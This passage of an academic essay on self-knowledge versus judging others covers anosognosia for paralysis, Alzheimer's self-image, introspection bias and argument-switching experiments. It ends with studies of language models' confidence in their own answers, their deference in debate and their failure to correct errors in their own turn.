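Fotopoulou and colleagues tested the link between intention and claim in 2008. They placed a rubber hand so that patients took it for their own left hand. Depending on the trial, the patient tried to move the hand, expected the experimenter to move it, or expected no movement. In the crucial trials, the rubber hand stayed still while the patient tried to move it. The experimenter asked, "Did your left hand move?" The four patients with anosognosia were more likely to say wrongly that it had moved when they had intended to move it. When they had expected someone else to move it, they correctly said that it had stayed still. Four patients who knew about their paralysis did not claim to have moved a motionless hand.

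The patients could see the hand equally well whether or not they were trying to move it, so neglect of that side cannot explain the difference. A general failure to notice when things go against expectation cannot explain it either. Both points favour Berti's version over Frith's, at least if the comparator uses sight as well as bodily sensation.

The experiment does not show whether the patients felt any movement. Someone who firmly believes that her arm works, and who has just tried to move it, has good reason to say that it moved even if she felt nothing. We cannot tell from a yes-or-no answer whether she inferred the movement or falsely felt it. The groups were also very small, and much of the argument in Jenkinson and Fotopoulou's review rests on their own experiments.

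The patients Berti and colleagues studied had damage in parts of the premotor cortex that seem to monitor whether movements match commands. Berti and colleagues also cite the finding that cold water in the ear, which stimulates the balance system, can temporarily stop the denial. They suggest that it briefly reactivates what is left of the comparator. This is plausible, but the stimulation probably affects other functions too.

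### What a false signal does not explain

A comparator checks a movement as it happens, but patients also have lasting beliefs about what they can do. Aimola Davies, White and Davies, in *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, therefore distinguish failing to experience a movement as failed from failing to believe that one is paralysed, and both from failing to understand what the paralysis prevents. They describe an 89-year-old woman, first reported by House and Hodges in 1988, who had been paralysed on the left side for six months. After the examiners demonstrated the paralysis, she rated the strength of her left hand at 0 out of 10 and her left leg at 2. She still insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if people would let her, although she used a wheelchair. A false feeling of movement cannot explain this, because she had accepted that the limbs barely worked.

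Other patients notice the failure but then lose the knowledge. In 1981 Willanger and colleagues examined 55 patients with strokes in the right half of the brain. Eleven admitted their difficulty only when the examiners had them try to move the limb, and the admission usually did not last. Fourteen others still denied it after at least three demonstrations. The comparator account fits these fourteen better than the eleven. The eleven could detect the failure, so it seems that their comparators worked well enough and that some other defect kept them from learning from what they had noticed.

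False claims of movement are also less common than the account suggests. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports them in about a third of patients who tried to move one arm and about half of those who tried to move both. It also reports that they can occur separately from outright denial. Many patients who deny being paralysed therefore do not claim to have just moved.

Some patients know that their leg is paralysed but not that their arm is. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest that there may be several comparators, each for its own function. This would explain these cases, but if researchers can add a comparator wherever they need one, the theory could explain almost any pattern of awareness. They concede that the emotional side of the disorder is harder to explain. Some patients answer differently when the examiner asks whether the arm is ever "naughty" instead of whether it is weak,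 although the wording changes neither the arm nor the comparator. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a recent review, still describes anosognosia as a failure of comparison, but allows that emotional factors may make awareness intolerable to the patient.

The false signal is probably one of several causes of anosognosia. It is the best available explanation of why some patients insist that their arm has just moved, but it does little to explain why others overrate themselves even though they know the arm didn't move.

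### Asking about someone in the same state

The comparator account is hardest to apply when patients change their answer because the question is about someone else. The main source is a study by Marcel and colleagues, in which patients rated both themselves and the examiner "in your present state". According to *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, 42 of the study's 64 patients had damage in the right half of the brain and 22 in the left. Twelve of the 42 were unaware of their weakness.

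The researchers first tested movement and sensation and had patients judge their performance immediately afterwards. They also tested memory and verbal fluency, and asked patients to predict their performance and then judge it. Patients then rated everyday actions for themselves and for the examiner. The list included tying a knot, clapping, shuffling cards, rowing a boat and unscrewing a bottle, which need two hands, and climbing a ladder and jumping, which need two legs. Patients explained how they would do the actions they had overrated. They also attempted three of the two-handed tasks and rated themselves again.

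The patients did not generally overestimate their other abilities, so the ratings do not reflect general optimism. No single impairment or combination of impairments accounted for all the patients with anosognosia. Some explained how they would manage a two-handed task as if nothing were wrong. Others gave bizarre explanations, such as that the arm had a cold, which suggests that they knew something was wrong with it.

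Besharati's *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke* (2015) reports that between 15 and 50 per cent of Marcel's anosognosic patients with right-hemisphere damage overrated themselves more than they overrated the other person. If the percentages refer to the twelve patients mentioned above, that is roughly two to six people. The effect therefore occurs in some patients but may well be absent in most.

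Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out that the comparator should contribute equally to both answers, so a broken comparator alone does not explain the difference. The account could still hold if the patient uses different evidence for the two questions. When she thinks about tying a knot herself, she may imagine doing it, and the imagined movement goes smoothly because her brain can still plan it. Thinking about the examiner may not make her imagine such a movement, so she would have to rely on general knowledge. If so, the difference should shrink when patients cannot easily imagine the movement, for example because they are tapping a complicated rhythm with the good hand while answering. The difference in ratings may also come from her long-standing opinion of her own abilities, or from a wish not to be disabled, neither of which would affect her ratings of the examiner.

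### The physiotherapist's opinion and the man in the wheelchair

*Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) reports two experiments that used a different third-person question. They compared 17 patients with anosognosia to 17 patients who knew about their paralysis, all with damage in the right half of the brain. Besharati's thesis describes two experiments with the same design and patient numbers, and gives the questions and scores in detail.

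In the thesis's first experiment, patients answered three general questions, such as "Can you move your left arm as normal?", and rated themselves on Marcel's seven actions. The answers gave a score from 0 (full awareness) to 100. Patients also answered as they thought their physiotherapist would, for example on whether the physiotherapist would expect their left arm to work normally. The order of the two sets varied, with a five-minute break between them.

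The patients with anosognosia had a median score of 59 for their own opinion and 46 for the physiotherapist's. The other patients scored 8 and 5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 2022 article reports that the patients with anosognosia were more aware of their own paralysis from the third-person perspective, in both group and individual analyses. However, their median of 46 is much closer to the score for their own opinion than to the near-zero scores of the aware patients, although the article's title describes third-person awareness as "preserved". The question also has a weakness that Marcel's does not, because a patient can think that the physiotherapist believes she is paralysed and is wrong about it.

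In the second experiment, the patients watched a 40-second video of a person in a wheelchair who moved the right arm and leg when an examiner asked, but could not move the left ones. They then rated that person on the same scale. The median score was 24 for the patients with anosognosia and 7.5 for the aware patients. The thesis reports this difference as statistically significant, but the article calls it only a trend. Either way, the patients with anosognosia were much closer to the truth about the stranger than about themselves. But the thesis acknowledges that the evidence differed, since patients had just watched the stranger fail to move the left arm and leg but judged themselves in an ordinary interview.

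A third experiment, reported in the thesis, better matched the evidence patients had about themselves and about others. It used twelve short stories about somebody who had lost the use of the left side after a stroke. Half began with words like "You have had a stroke", and half were about another person. Patients answered questions about what the characters thought or felt. The 19 patients with anosognosia answered a median of 33 per cent correctly on stories about "you" and 52 per cent on stories about somebody else. The 19 aware patients scored 77 per cent on both. Of the 19 patients with anosognosia, 15 did better on the stories about others, 12 of them by at least 25 percentage points, and three did better on the stories about themselves.

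Both versions of the text gave equivalent facts, so a false signal from the arm does not obviously explain this gap. The signal could matter only if the word "you" led patients to consult their own bodies and disregard the story. A prior conviction that one is well would explain the gap more simply. In this experiment, unlike the others, patients had to work out what people think rather than whether a limb moves, and the same group had already found that patients with anosognosia have trouble with such questions. Besharati notes that the design cannot fully separate the two difficulties.

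The thesis also summarises a 2011 study by Moro and colleagues, in which eleven patients with anosognosia rated how well they could do things such as dressing or driving, and then how well a paralysed patient in front of them could do them. Four were unaware only of their own disability, and seven were also unaware of the other patient's.

| Study | What patients compared | Patients with anosognosia who did better on the other person |
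|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran | Own arm and another person's motionless arm | 1 of 3 |
| Marcel and colleagues | Own ability and the examiner's in the same state | 15 to 50 per cent |
| Moro and colleagues | Own ability and a paralysed patient's | 4 of 11 |
| Besharati, third experiment | Stories about "you" and about somebody else | 15 of 19 |

The proportions probably differ because the questions differed as well as the patients. Still, they show that a third-person advantage is common in anosognosia but not part of its definition. A false signal from one's own arm may explain patients such as Moro's four, but not the seven who also misjudged the other person's arm, unless watching someone else somehow triggers the same signal.

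Video most clearly changes the evidence people have about themselves. In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues filmed a severely anosognosic woman while an examiner asked whether she could move her left arm and then had her try to reach for the examiner's hand with it. She reached with her right. When she watched the recording, she recognised her paralysis at once, and she still did a month later. Looking directly at the arm does not usually have this effect, even when the examiner brings it to the patient's good side. As she watched, no fresh intention to move could mislead her, but seeing herself from outside may also have helped. She recovered so completely that the researchers could not test which of these mattered, and because her stroke was recent, they could not rule out that she would have recovered anyway. Her mood was lower afterwards, and she said that she had kept hoping she could move,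 so emotion may have played a part too. A study of psychosis, described in *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease*, suggests that the person on the screen need not be oneself. Patients became more aware of their symptoms after watching a video of themselves in an acute episode, and so did patients who watched an actor portray someone having one.

### Introspection and the traits others see better

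Healthy people also use different evidence about themselves and others. Most people think they are less biased than the average person, which cannot be true of most people if they are comparing themselves with a typical peer. Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior*, traced this to how people look for bias. When people judged their own bias, they gave more weight to their thoughts and motives than to their behaviour, but they did not do this when they judged others. Someone who has favoured a friend's application may search her mind, find no wish to be unfair, and conclude that she was fair. But much bias works without the person's awareness, so finding nothing is weak evidence of fairness. Pronin calls this misplaced trust in one's own introspections the introspection illusion.

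People judge others by their behaviour partly because they cannot see others' thoughts, but they also give introspective evidence less weight when it is someone else's. When Pronin and Kugler gave observers access to the thoughts of the person they were judging, the observers still did not rely on those thoughts as much as the person herself did. In a further experiment, people who had read about how little introspection reveals of unconscious influences stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers.

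A biased person has no feeling of bias and takes its absence as proof that she is unbiased, whereas a patient with anosognosia may falsely feel that her arm moved. Both would do better to rely on what an observer can see.

Observers judge some traits better than people judge themselves, but not all. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) had 165 people rate their own personalities, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. Vazire compared these ratings with measures from behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own neuroticism, which includes anxiety. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity. All three groups judged extraversion, which includes talkativeness, about equally well.

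Vazire had predicted this pattern from how easy each trait is to observe and how much it matters to people's opinion of themselves. Anxiety is hard to see from outside, so the person herself has more evidence. Intelligence matters a great deal to people's opinion of themselves, and wishing to be intelligent can distort their judgment of their own intelligence more than a friend's judgment of it. Talkativeness is easy to see and less a matter of pride, so nobody has much of an advantage. Someone can therefore have a third-person advantage for one trait and a first-person advantage for another, and this may well not require two systems for judging people. But Vazire studied lasting traits, whereas Carruthers's theory concerns passing thoughts, so neither advantage is direct evidence for or against that theory.

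### A private signal that misleads

If the comparator account is right about some patients, they misjudge themselves because of evidence that nobody else has. An observer cannot feel the patient's expectation of movement and has to go by the motionless arm. The patient would judge more accurately if she lacked the private signal or could disregard it. A third-person advantage is therefore compatible with privileged access, which need not be accurate.

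In the rubber-hand experiment, the patients may have been right about their own minds. They claimed to have moved when they had intended to, and generally did not when they had expected someone else to move the hand. Their only mistake was to take the intention as evidence that the hand had moved. A philosopher who believes in privileged access could say that they knew their intentions directly and drew a false conclusion about their arms.

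Carruthers could reply that nothing here requires direct knowledge of an intention. On his theory, the mindreading system receives bodily sensations and mental images, which he already grants are private. The predicted feeling of a movement could count as such an image. The system would then interpret the feeling as it interprets any other evidence and conclude, wrongly, that the arm had moved. He explains some symptoms of schizophrenia similarly, as sound interpretation of faulty signals from the control of movement. People would then be judging private evidence about themselves in the same way they judge evidence about others.

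The rubber-hand experiment does not decide between these readings, because the patients had also heard the experimenter tell them to move the hand and so had public evidence of what they intended. A better test would let patients choose silently between drawing a circle and drawing a line with the paralysed hand while the good hand draws a line. Garbarini's method could then reveal the choice, because the good hand's line should bulge if the patient has planned a circle. Researchers could compare the line's shape with what the patient says she chose. If the two usually match, she has a private and accurate source of knowledge about her intention. That source may still be the predicted feeling of the movement, which Carruthers would say she interprets.

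## Strong prior opinions of oneself and one's own answers

Someone may judge herself less accurately than she judges others, even if she applies the same rule to everyone and has equally good evidence about everyone, because she starts with a stronger opinion of herself. Statisticians call the opinion a person holds before seeing a piece of evidence her prior. A patient who has moved her left arm every day for seventy years has good reason to expect it to move now, but she has no such history with a stranger's arm.

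### One demonstration, two starting points

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. It is simplest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false).

Suppose an examiner asks someone to lift an arm and the arm stays still. A healthy arm might also stay still, if the person misheard or didn't feel like moving it, but suppose that staying still is ten times more likely if the arm is paralysed. The fraction in brackets is then 1/10 for the claim "this arm can move".

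The patient is 95 per cent sure that she can move her own arm, which is odds of 19 to 1. The demonstration reduces the odds to 1.9 to 1, so she should still be about 66 per cent sure. She has no idea whether the stranger can move his arm, so his odds start out even. A demonstration of the same strength reduces them to 0.1 to 1, or about 9 per cent. She will therefore conclude, by correct reasoning in both cases, that he is paralysed and she is not. The table continues the calculation for further demonstrations of the same strength.

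| Demonstrations | "I can move my arm" | "He can move his arm" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 50% |
| One | 66% | 9% |
| Two | 16% | 1% |
| Three | 2% | 0.1% |

So a strong prior delays the right conclusion but does not prevent it. After three demonstrations, the patient would still think her arm more likely than not to work only if she had started out more than 99.9 per cent sure. Many people are ordinarily that sure of their arms, but she is in hospital after a stroke and has reason to be less sure. But repeated demonstrations count in full only if they are independent. If she blames tiredness, that explains all three failures, and the third adds little to the first.

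A strong prior has the same effect as the raised threshold in the earlier example of the woman who marks her own and other people's answers. Her threshold of 1 for her own answers is best if about 82 per cent of them are right, and her threshold of 0 for other people's answers is best if half of them are right.

Two other things can look like a strong prior. One is a wish, such as the wish not to be disabled. The other is a habit of consistency, in which a person keeps giving an answer because she has already given it. A prior should change given enough evidence, whether or not the conclusion is welcome. A wish should make a person resist evidence only when it goes against a conclusion she welcomes. A habit of consistency should make her keep even an answer nobody cares about, but only while she remembers or can see that she gave it.

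### Patients whose opinion does not change

The eleven patients in Willanger's study who admitted their difficulty only for a while seem to have changed their minds in response to the evidence and then gone back to their old opinion. *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments* describes how this could happen. A patient with normal feeling in the limb may notice each failure vividly but never reach the right belief, because she does not form a lasting memory of the experience. In the table's terms, she would be 16 per cent sure that her arm works by the end of the examination and 95 per cent sure again the next morning.

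A patient who denies her paralysis may not consult the evidence from her arm at all. When people are asked whether they are paralysed, they normally answer from what they already know of their bodies, without testing their limbs. That knowledge is up to date for nearly everyone, but hers is not, so if she answers this way she will be wrong about herself however good the evidence is. She has no stored knowledge of a stranger's arm, so she has to look at it.

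Neither explanation fits the fourteen patients who still denied their paralysis after at least three demonstrations. Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier proposed in 2013 that patients with anosognosia have general difficulty revising beliefs, and tested this with riddles. Patients had to guess a word from increasingly informative clues and say how sure they were after each one. Those with anosognosia were surer than other stroke patients when they had few clues, and they tended to keep a wrong first guess when later clues contradicted it. The riddles were not about the patients, so neither a high opinion of themselves nor a wish to be well explains this result. The groups were small, though, and the experiment does not show that the same difficulty causes the denial.

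A general difficulty in revising beliefs should also affect judgments of other people, but combined with a strong prior it can still produce a third-person advantage. Suppose that each demonstration reduces the patient's odds by a factor of 1.8 instead of 10, because she gives it a quarter of its proper weight. She would still be 77 per cent sure after three demonstrations that she can move her own arm, but only 36 per cent sure after one that the stranger can move his. She would be wrong about herself and right about him, although she discounts the evidence equally in both cases. If this is the explanation, she should also misjudge someone whose health she has taken for granted for years, such as her husband, if he had a stroke as well.

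Some patients also have weaker evidence than others against their old opinion of themselves. Berti and colleagues have argued that studies of anosognosia should include only completely paralysed people, because a patient who can still move the limb a little is partly right to say that she can. Her old opinion is consistent with seeing her weak arm rise halfway, but not with seeing it stay still.

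### An outdated self-image in Alzheimer's disease

People with Alzheimer's disease often overrate their own memory. In the 1980s, the psychiatrist Barry Reisberg and colleagues asked patients to rate their own memory and their spouse's. Patients at later stages had worse memory problems but tended to acknowledge fewer of them, while they still rated their spouses realistically. In a 1991 study by Susan McGlynn and Alfred Kaszniak, patients and their relatives predicted how well they and each other would do on mental tests. The patients overestimated their own performance but predicted their relatives' fairly accurately.

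Daniel Mograbi and colleagues suggested in 2009 that the stored image these patients have of themselves no longer changes, and called this the "petrified self". To revise her opinion of her memory, a person has to remember the occasions on which it failed, and the disease impairs that ability. She may notice that she has forgotten a name and be upset about it, but she soon forgets the episode and is left with her old opinion. On this account, her prior accurately describes her as she was before the disease.

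This makes the third-person advantage less surprising, because the relative's memory has not declined. If a patient formed her opinions of her own memory and her healthy husband's ten years ago, only the one about him is still true, so she could judge him correctly without having updated either. A fairer comparison would use a relative whose memory had also failed recently. If the patient overrated both of them, the cause would be an inability to update her opinion of anybody. If she overrated only herself, something would be preventing her from updating her opinion of herself in particular. The studies of patients and healthy spouses can't distinguish these possibilities, so they are weak evidence for a self-specific blind spot.

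### Not wanting to know

The oldest psychological explanation of anosognosia is that patients cannot bear the truth. Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued for it in 1955, partly because relatives described many patients as people who had always regarded illness as a failing. The explanation easily accounts for a third-person advantage, since patients can admit that somebody else is paralysed without distress. It also fits the effect of the word "naughty" on some patients' answers, and the low mood of the woman who had just recognised her paralysis on video.

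As a full explanation it does badly. Three kinds of evidence from the previous section count against it:

- Some people denied a paralysis that a barbiturate injection had caused only temporarily, although they had little to fear from it.
- Cold water in the ear can suspend the denial, and there is no obvious reason why it should remove a wish.
- Some patients know that their leg is paralysed but not their arm.

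Anosognosia is also more common after damage to the right half of the brain, which paralyses the left side of the body, although most people would find it worse to lose the use of their right hand. Researchers may miss some cases after damage to the left half, because it often impairs language. Anosognosia is usually strongest soon after the stroke, whereas one might expect a defence against bad news to develop as the person takes in the news.

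When an examiner asks patients who are unaware of their paralysis to lift a tray, they typically take hold of one side, as if their other hand were going to take the opposite side. Patients who know that they are paralysed grasp the tray in the middle. The unaware patients' belief guides what they do as well as what they say, so they are not merely saying what they would like to be true, although a wish may still be part of the cause of a sincere belief.

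Patients who don't mention their paralysis aren't always avoiding the subject either. *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments* describes a study by Baier and Karnath of 128 stroke patients, seventeen of whom did not mention their weakness at first but acknowledged it as soon as the examiner asked. Sixteen of the seventeen had already mentioned other symptoms of the stroke, probably the ones that bothered them most.

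A wish could influence the calculation, so it need not compete with a strong prior as an explanation. A patient who dreads being disabled may start out more confident that her arm works than she has reason to be, or find excuses for its stillness more plausible than they are. If she thinks her arm is quite likely to be stiff or tired, its lying still is no longer, for her, ten times more likely if it is paralysed than if it is not. The evidence suggests that emotion strengthens denial in some patients, but not that emotion can produce denial without brain damage.

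### Rejecting one's own argument

Researchers can mislead healthy people about who wrote something. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues gave 237 people five reasoning problems online. Each problem was a syllogism with an unstated premise and five possible conclusions. Participants chose a conclusion and explained why. They then saw all five problems again, along with their own earlier answer and another participant's answer and argument, and could change their answers.

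For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as somebody else's, and an answer she had not given as hers. The answer credited to her was the most common wrong one if she had been right, and the correct one if she had been wrong.

About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed. Of those who had not, 56 per cent rejected the argument that was really their own. They rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 per cent of those for right answers. Their accuracy on the problem rose from 41 to 62 per cent.

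In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. The researchers made the switch only after that. Among people who did not notice it, writing an argument for the switched problem had led 24 per cent of those with a correct answer to abandon it, and 20 per cent of those with a wrong one, so it did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. When the researchers presented their arguments as someone else's, they rejected 43 per cent of those for correct answers and 69 per cent of those for wrong ones. Their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, rose from about zero to about 0.7.

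A change of threshold cannot explain this, because it would have left d′ unchanged. But besides changing the name on the argument, the researchers had given the participant a false belief about her own answer, so she was now reading an argument against the answer she thought she had given. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement matters because people examine an argument loosely whenever they accept its conclusion, whoever wrote it. If so, participants were lenient towards their own arguments because those arguments supported conclusions they already accepted.

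The results also reflect a good deal of loyalty to answers participants believed were their own. Rejecting the argument meant keeping the answer credited to them, so more than half of those who did not notice the switch stood by an answer they had never given. When the argument was for a wrong answer, rejecting it meant keeping the correct one. Some of participants' apparent skill at judging arguments may therefore have come from recognizing a correct answer once they believed it was theirs.

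According to Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a sceptic could say that some participants were not paying much attention. The researchers excluded those who noticed the switch, who tended to have done better on the problems. In the first experiment, 64 per cent of those who had solved the switched problem noticed, compared with 41 per cent of those who had not. Inattention would explain why the remaining participants wrote poor arguments, but not why they then rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones. Still, someone who doesn't notice that her answer has changed probably did not hold it very firmly, so the finding may not extend to opinions people have thought about at length.

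Trouche and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. They draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason best in discussion with others. A speaker can start with a weak argument because the listener will point out its faults, but the listener has to be careful to avoid being misled. Carruthers similarly suggests that people check other people's words more closely than their own. The effort explanation doesn't assume wishful thinking or a high opinion of oneself, only that speakers stop looking for faults once they have something to say.

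### A model that can see its first answer

With a language model, an experimenter can remove the earlier answer from the record and ask again. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, mainly with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked it which of two figures was a given city's latitude and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. In a second turn, they gave it advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. Gemma saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place, and then gave a final answer.

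Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5 per cent when it could not. When the advice contradicted the first answer, these rates were 39.2 and 85.0 per cent. When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, Gemma never changed its answer.

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's final confidence with that of an ideal observer, which applies Bayes' rule to Gemma's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. Suppose Gemma is 75 per cent sure of option b, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time recommends a. The odds in favour of b fall from 3 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1, so an ideal observer would still be 56 per cent sure of b and would keep it. When Gemma could not see its first answer, disagreement shifted its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the ideal observer's, on average. In this example, a shift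 of that size would lower Gemma's confidence in b from 75 to about 27 per cent, and it would switch to a. The table shows how far Gemma's confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal observer's, on average.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 points | 21 points too high |
| Agreed | 5 points too high | 9 points too high |
| Disagreed | 30 points too low | 9 points too high |

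Gemma gave its own answer too much weight in some conditions and too little in others. When the advice disagreed with its answer, Gemma tended to give the advice too much weight. Showing Gemma its answer largely offset this, and its confidence came closer to the ideal than when the answer was hidden.

The effect of seeing the answer does not seem to come from a strong prior. Gemma's prior was the same whether or not it saw its answer, and Gemma matched the ideal observer almost exactly when it saw neither advice nor its answer. Seeing the answer should have added nothing, because the initial confidence already reflected whatever had led Gemma to choose it. It is also hard to see what motive a model could have for defending one latitude over another. The remaining explanation is a habit of consistency, which is how Kumaran and colleagues interpret the result. They compare it with an experiment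 in which people first decided which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. People's estimates shifted towards the direction they had chosen. Committing to a choice saves people from having to keep every possibility in mind.

Two further experiments make simpler explanations less likely. The first tested whether Gemma was copying the visible answer without reconsidering the question. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even, which Gemma could answer perfectly, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 8.8 per cent when the visible answer was its own. The second tested whether Gemma was relying more on text in the prompt than on knowledge from its training. The effect was about as large when the researchers invented the cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt.

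In a third experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2 per cent of cases when the answer was visible and in 31.3 per cent when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change it. They conclude that Gemma sticks to an answer only if the answer is its own.

The published prompt gives some support to a different reading, because it says the other model's accuracy "is unknown". Gemma got about three-quarters of such questions right, and if its behaviour somehow reflected that, it had more reason to trust its own answer than the other model's. An experimenter could remove this difference by stating the same accuracy for both. The prompt also appears to have changed only the description of who gave the answer, not the answer's position. If so, the stated authorship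 mattered even with the position fixed, which Tsui's comparison could not show.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer may serve as a proxy for the evidence that produced it. Gemma would then be engaging in self-interpretation, roughly as Bem thought his participants did, by using what it had said to infer what it must have had reason to think. But if Gemma read all answers the same way, regardless of who gave them, another model's answer should also have had some influence, unless Gemma treated an answer of "unknown" accuracy as worthless.

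The effect also occurred in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, though its strength varied. GPT-4o hardly ever changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. When the advice disagreed with its answer, it switched 84 per cent of the time if the answer was visible and 88 per cent if it was hidden.

### Confidence in one's own turn, and deference in debate

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar effect without any adviser. They took multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, put each of the four options in turn either in the model's reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. Six models that anyone can download were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it was in their own reply, depending on the measure of confidence.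 For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points.

The increase occurred for both right and wrong answers, as one would expect if the models started with a higher opinion of anything in their own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this self-consistency and think the model in effect assumes it would not have given an answer it wasn't confident in.

That assumption is reasonable as long as the model really did choose the answer. One of the six, Llama 3.1 70B, chose correctly 79 per cent of the time when it answered the questions itself, whereas an arbitrary option is correct 25 per cent of the time. A model that takes the text in its turn for its own choice therefore has good reason to be surer of it. This misleads the model here only because the experimenters put every option in its turn, and three in four were wrong. So the models may have reasoned soundly from a prior that the experiment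 made false. This is hard to distinguish from a mere habit, particularly as at least one version of the question also changed from "the answer" to "your answer".

Other experiments show the opposite bias. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of a model answer a question, see one another's answers and answer again. They represent each copy's belief as a number for every possible answer, and an answer's probability is its share of the total. When a copy and its partner disagree, the copy adds one weight to the number for its own answer and another to the number for its partner's. Suppose a copy answered A and its partner answered B, and the copy's numbers are 6 for A and 4 for B. If it adds 1 to A and 5 to B, the totals are 7 and 9, and it will probably switch to B. If it adds 1 to each, the totals are 7 and 5, and it will probably keep A.

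Choi and colleagues separated a model's opinion of an answer from its bias about who gave it by removing the labels that showed which answer was whose. Without the labels, only a copy's beliefs could make it prefer one answer. With the labels, copies of Qwen 32B that disagreed were 61 percentage points more likely to adopt the partner's answer than to repeat their own on the same kind of multiple-choice questions. Without them, the difference was 2 points. Deference was much more common than self-preference among the models they tested, although Mistral 7B favored its own answers on school mathematics problems.

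## Checking that is not set off by one's own errors

Someone may have good evidence about herself, no inflated opinion of herself and all the knowledge she needs, and still miss her own mistake because nothing prompts her to look for it. A proofreader may check strangers' letters but post her own without rereading them. Her chance of catching a misspelling is the chance that she checks the letter multiplied by the chance that she finds the mistake when she checks. Suppose she finds 80 per cent of the mistakes in any letter she checks, and checks nine in ten of the strangers' letters but only one in ten of her own. She then catches 72 per cent of their mistakes and 8 per cent of hers.

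If someone misses her own errors because they don't prompt her to check, a reminder should close the gap between how well she judges herself and how well she judges others. A reminder should help much less if she has misleading evidence about herself or a strong prior opinion of herself. It was enough for the seventeen patients in Baier and Karnath's study, who acknowledged their weakness when asked. It was not enough for the fourteen patients in Willanger's study who kept denying their paralysis, so a missing prompt cannot explain their denial.

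### Speaking and listening at once

The clearest human example comes from jargon aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with it speak fluently, but many of their words are wrong or invented, and they often don't seem to notice. *Attention and anosognosia* (Shuren, Hammond and colleagues, 1995) describes a man with severe jargon aphasia who could still understand what he heard. He was unaware of his errors while he was talking, when he had to speak and listen at the same time, but he noticed them in a recording of his speech.

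One explanation is that speaking and listening compete for attention, and that producing words after the brain damage may take so much effort that too little attention is left for checking them. Maher and colleagues (1994), in *Lack of Error Awareness in an Aphasic Patient*, list reduced attention among the suggested causes, along with a failure of feedback and damage to the knowledge of word meanings, which would also impair comprehension. Damaged comprehension is an unlikely cause in Shuren's patient, who could pick out the errors when he only had to listen.

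The recording changed more than the demands on his attention, though. While he was talking he knew what he meant to say, and he may have heard the intended word instead of the one he produced, much as the stroke patients may have mistaken a planned movement for a real one. To separate these explanations, researchers could have him listen to the recording while doing another demanding task, and listen for errors in a stranger's speech while talking himself. If he missed errors in both tests, competing demands would be the likely cause. If he missed them only in his own live speech, hearing the intended word would be a better explanation.

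Linguists disagree about whether people check their own speech with the same system they use to understand other people's speech. *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* argues that they do, a position similar to Carruthers's view of thoughts. Some evidence from aphasia supports it. People with Wernicke's aphasia, who understand speech poorly, are less aware of their language problems than people with Broca's aphasia. People with conduction aphasia, whose comprehension is intact, notice their errors and repeatedly try to correct them. But Nickels and Howard, and later Nozari and colleagues, found no correlation between how well people with aphasia understood speech and how well they monitored their own.

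Shuren's patient suggests a way to reconcile these findings. If checking one's speech takes both comprehension and spare attention, some people will understand speech well but still miss their own errors, which would weaken the correlation. But unless researchers measured attention separately, this explanation would also protect the theory from most unfavourable results.

### The same error in two places

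In Self-Correction Bench, Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, as in the 1 + 1 example. The benchmark has three sets of problems:

- 286 trivial questions, such as 1 + 1, with an obviously wrong answer;
- 1,313 school mathematics problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution;
- 448 harder problems, with wrong solutions that language models had really produced.

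Another model judges whether the tested model arrives at the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (share of right answers when the error is in the model's turn ÷ share when it is in the user's message).

For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B correctly solved 65.2 per cent of the school problems when the error was the user's and 1.9 per cent when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1 per cent. A value of zero would mean it did equally well in both cases, and a negative value would mean it did better with errors in its own turn.

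The formula fits the proofreader's case. If a check succeeds equally often wherever the error is, the chance of success cancels out of the fraction, and the blind spot measures how much less often the model checks its own turn. Tsui interprets the blind spot this way, as a failure to use a capability that the model has.

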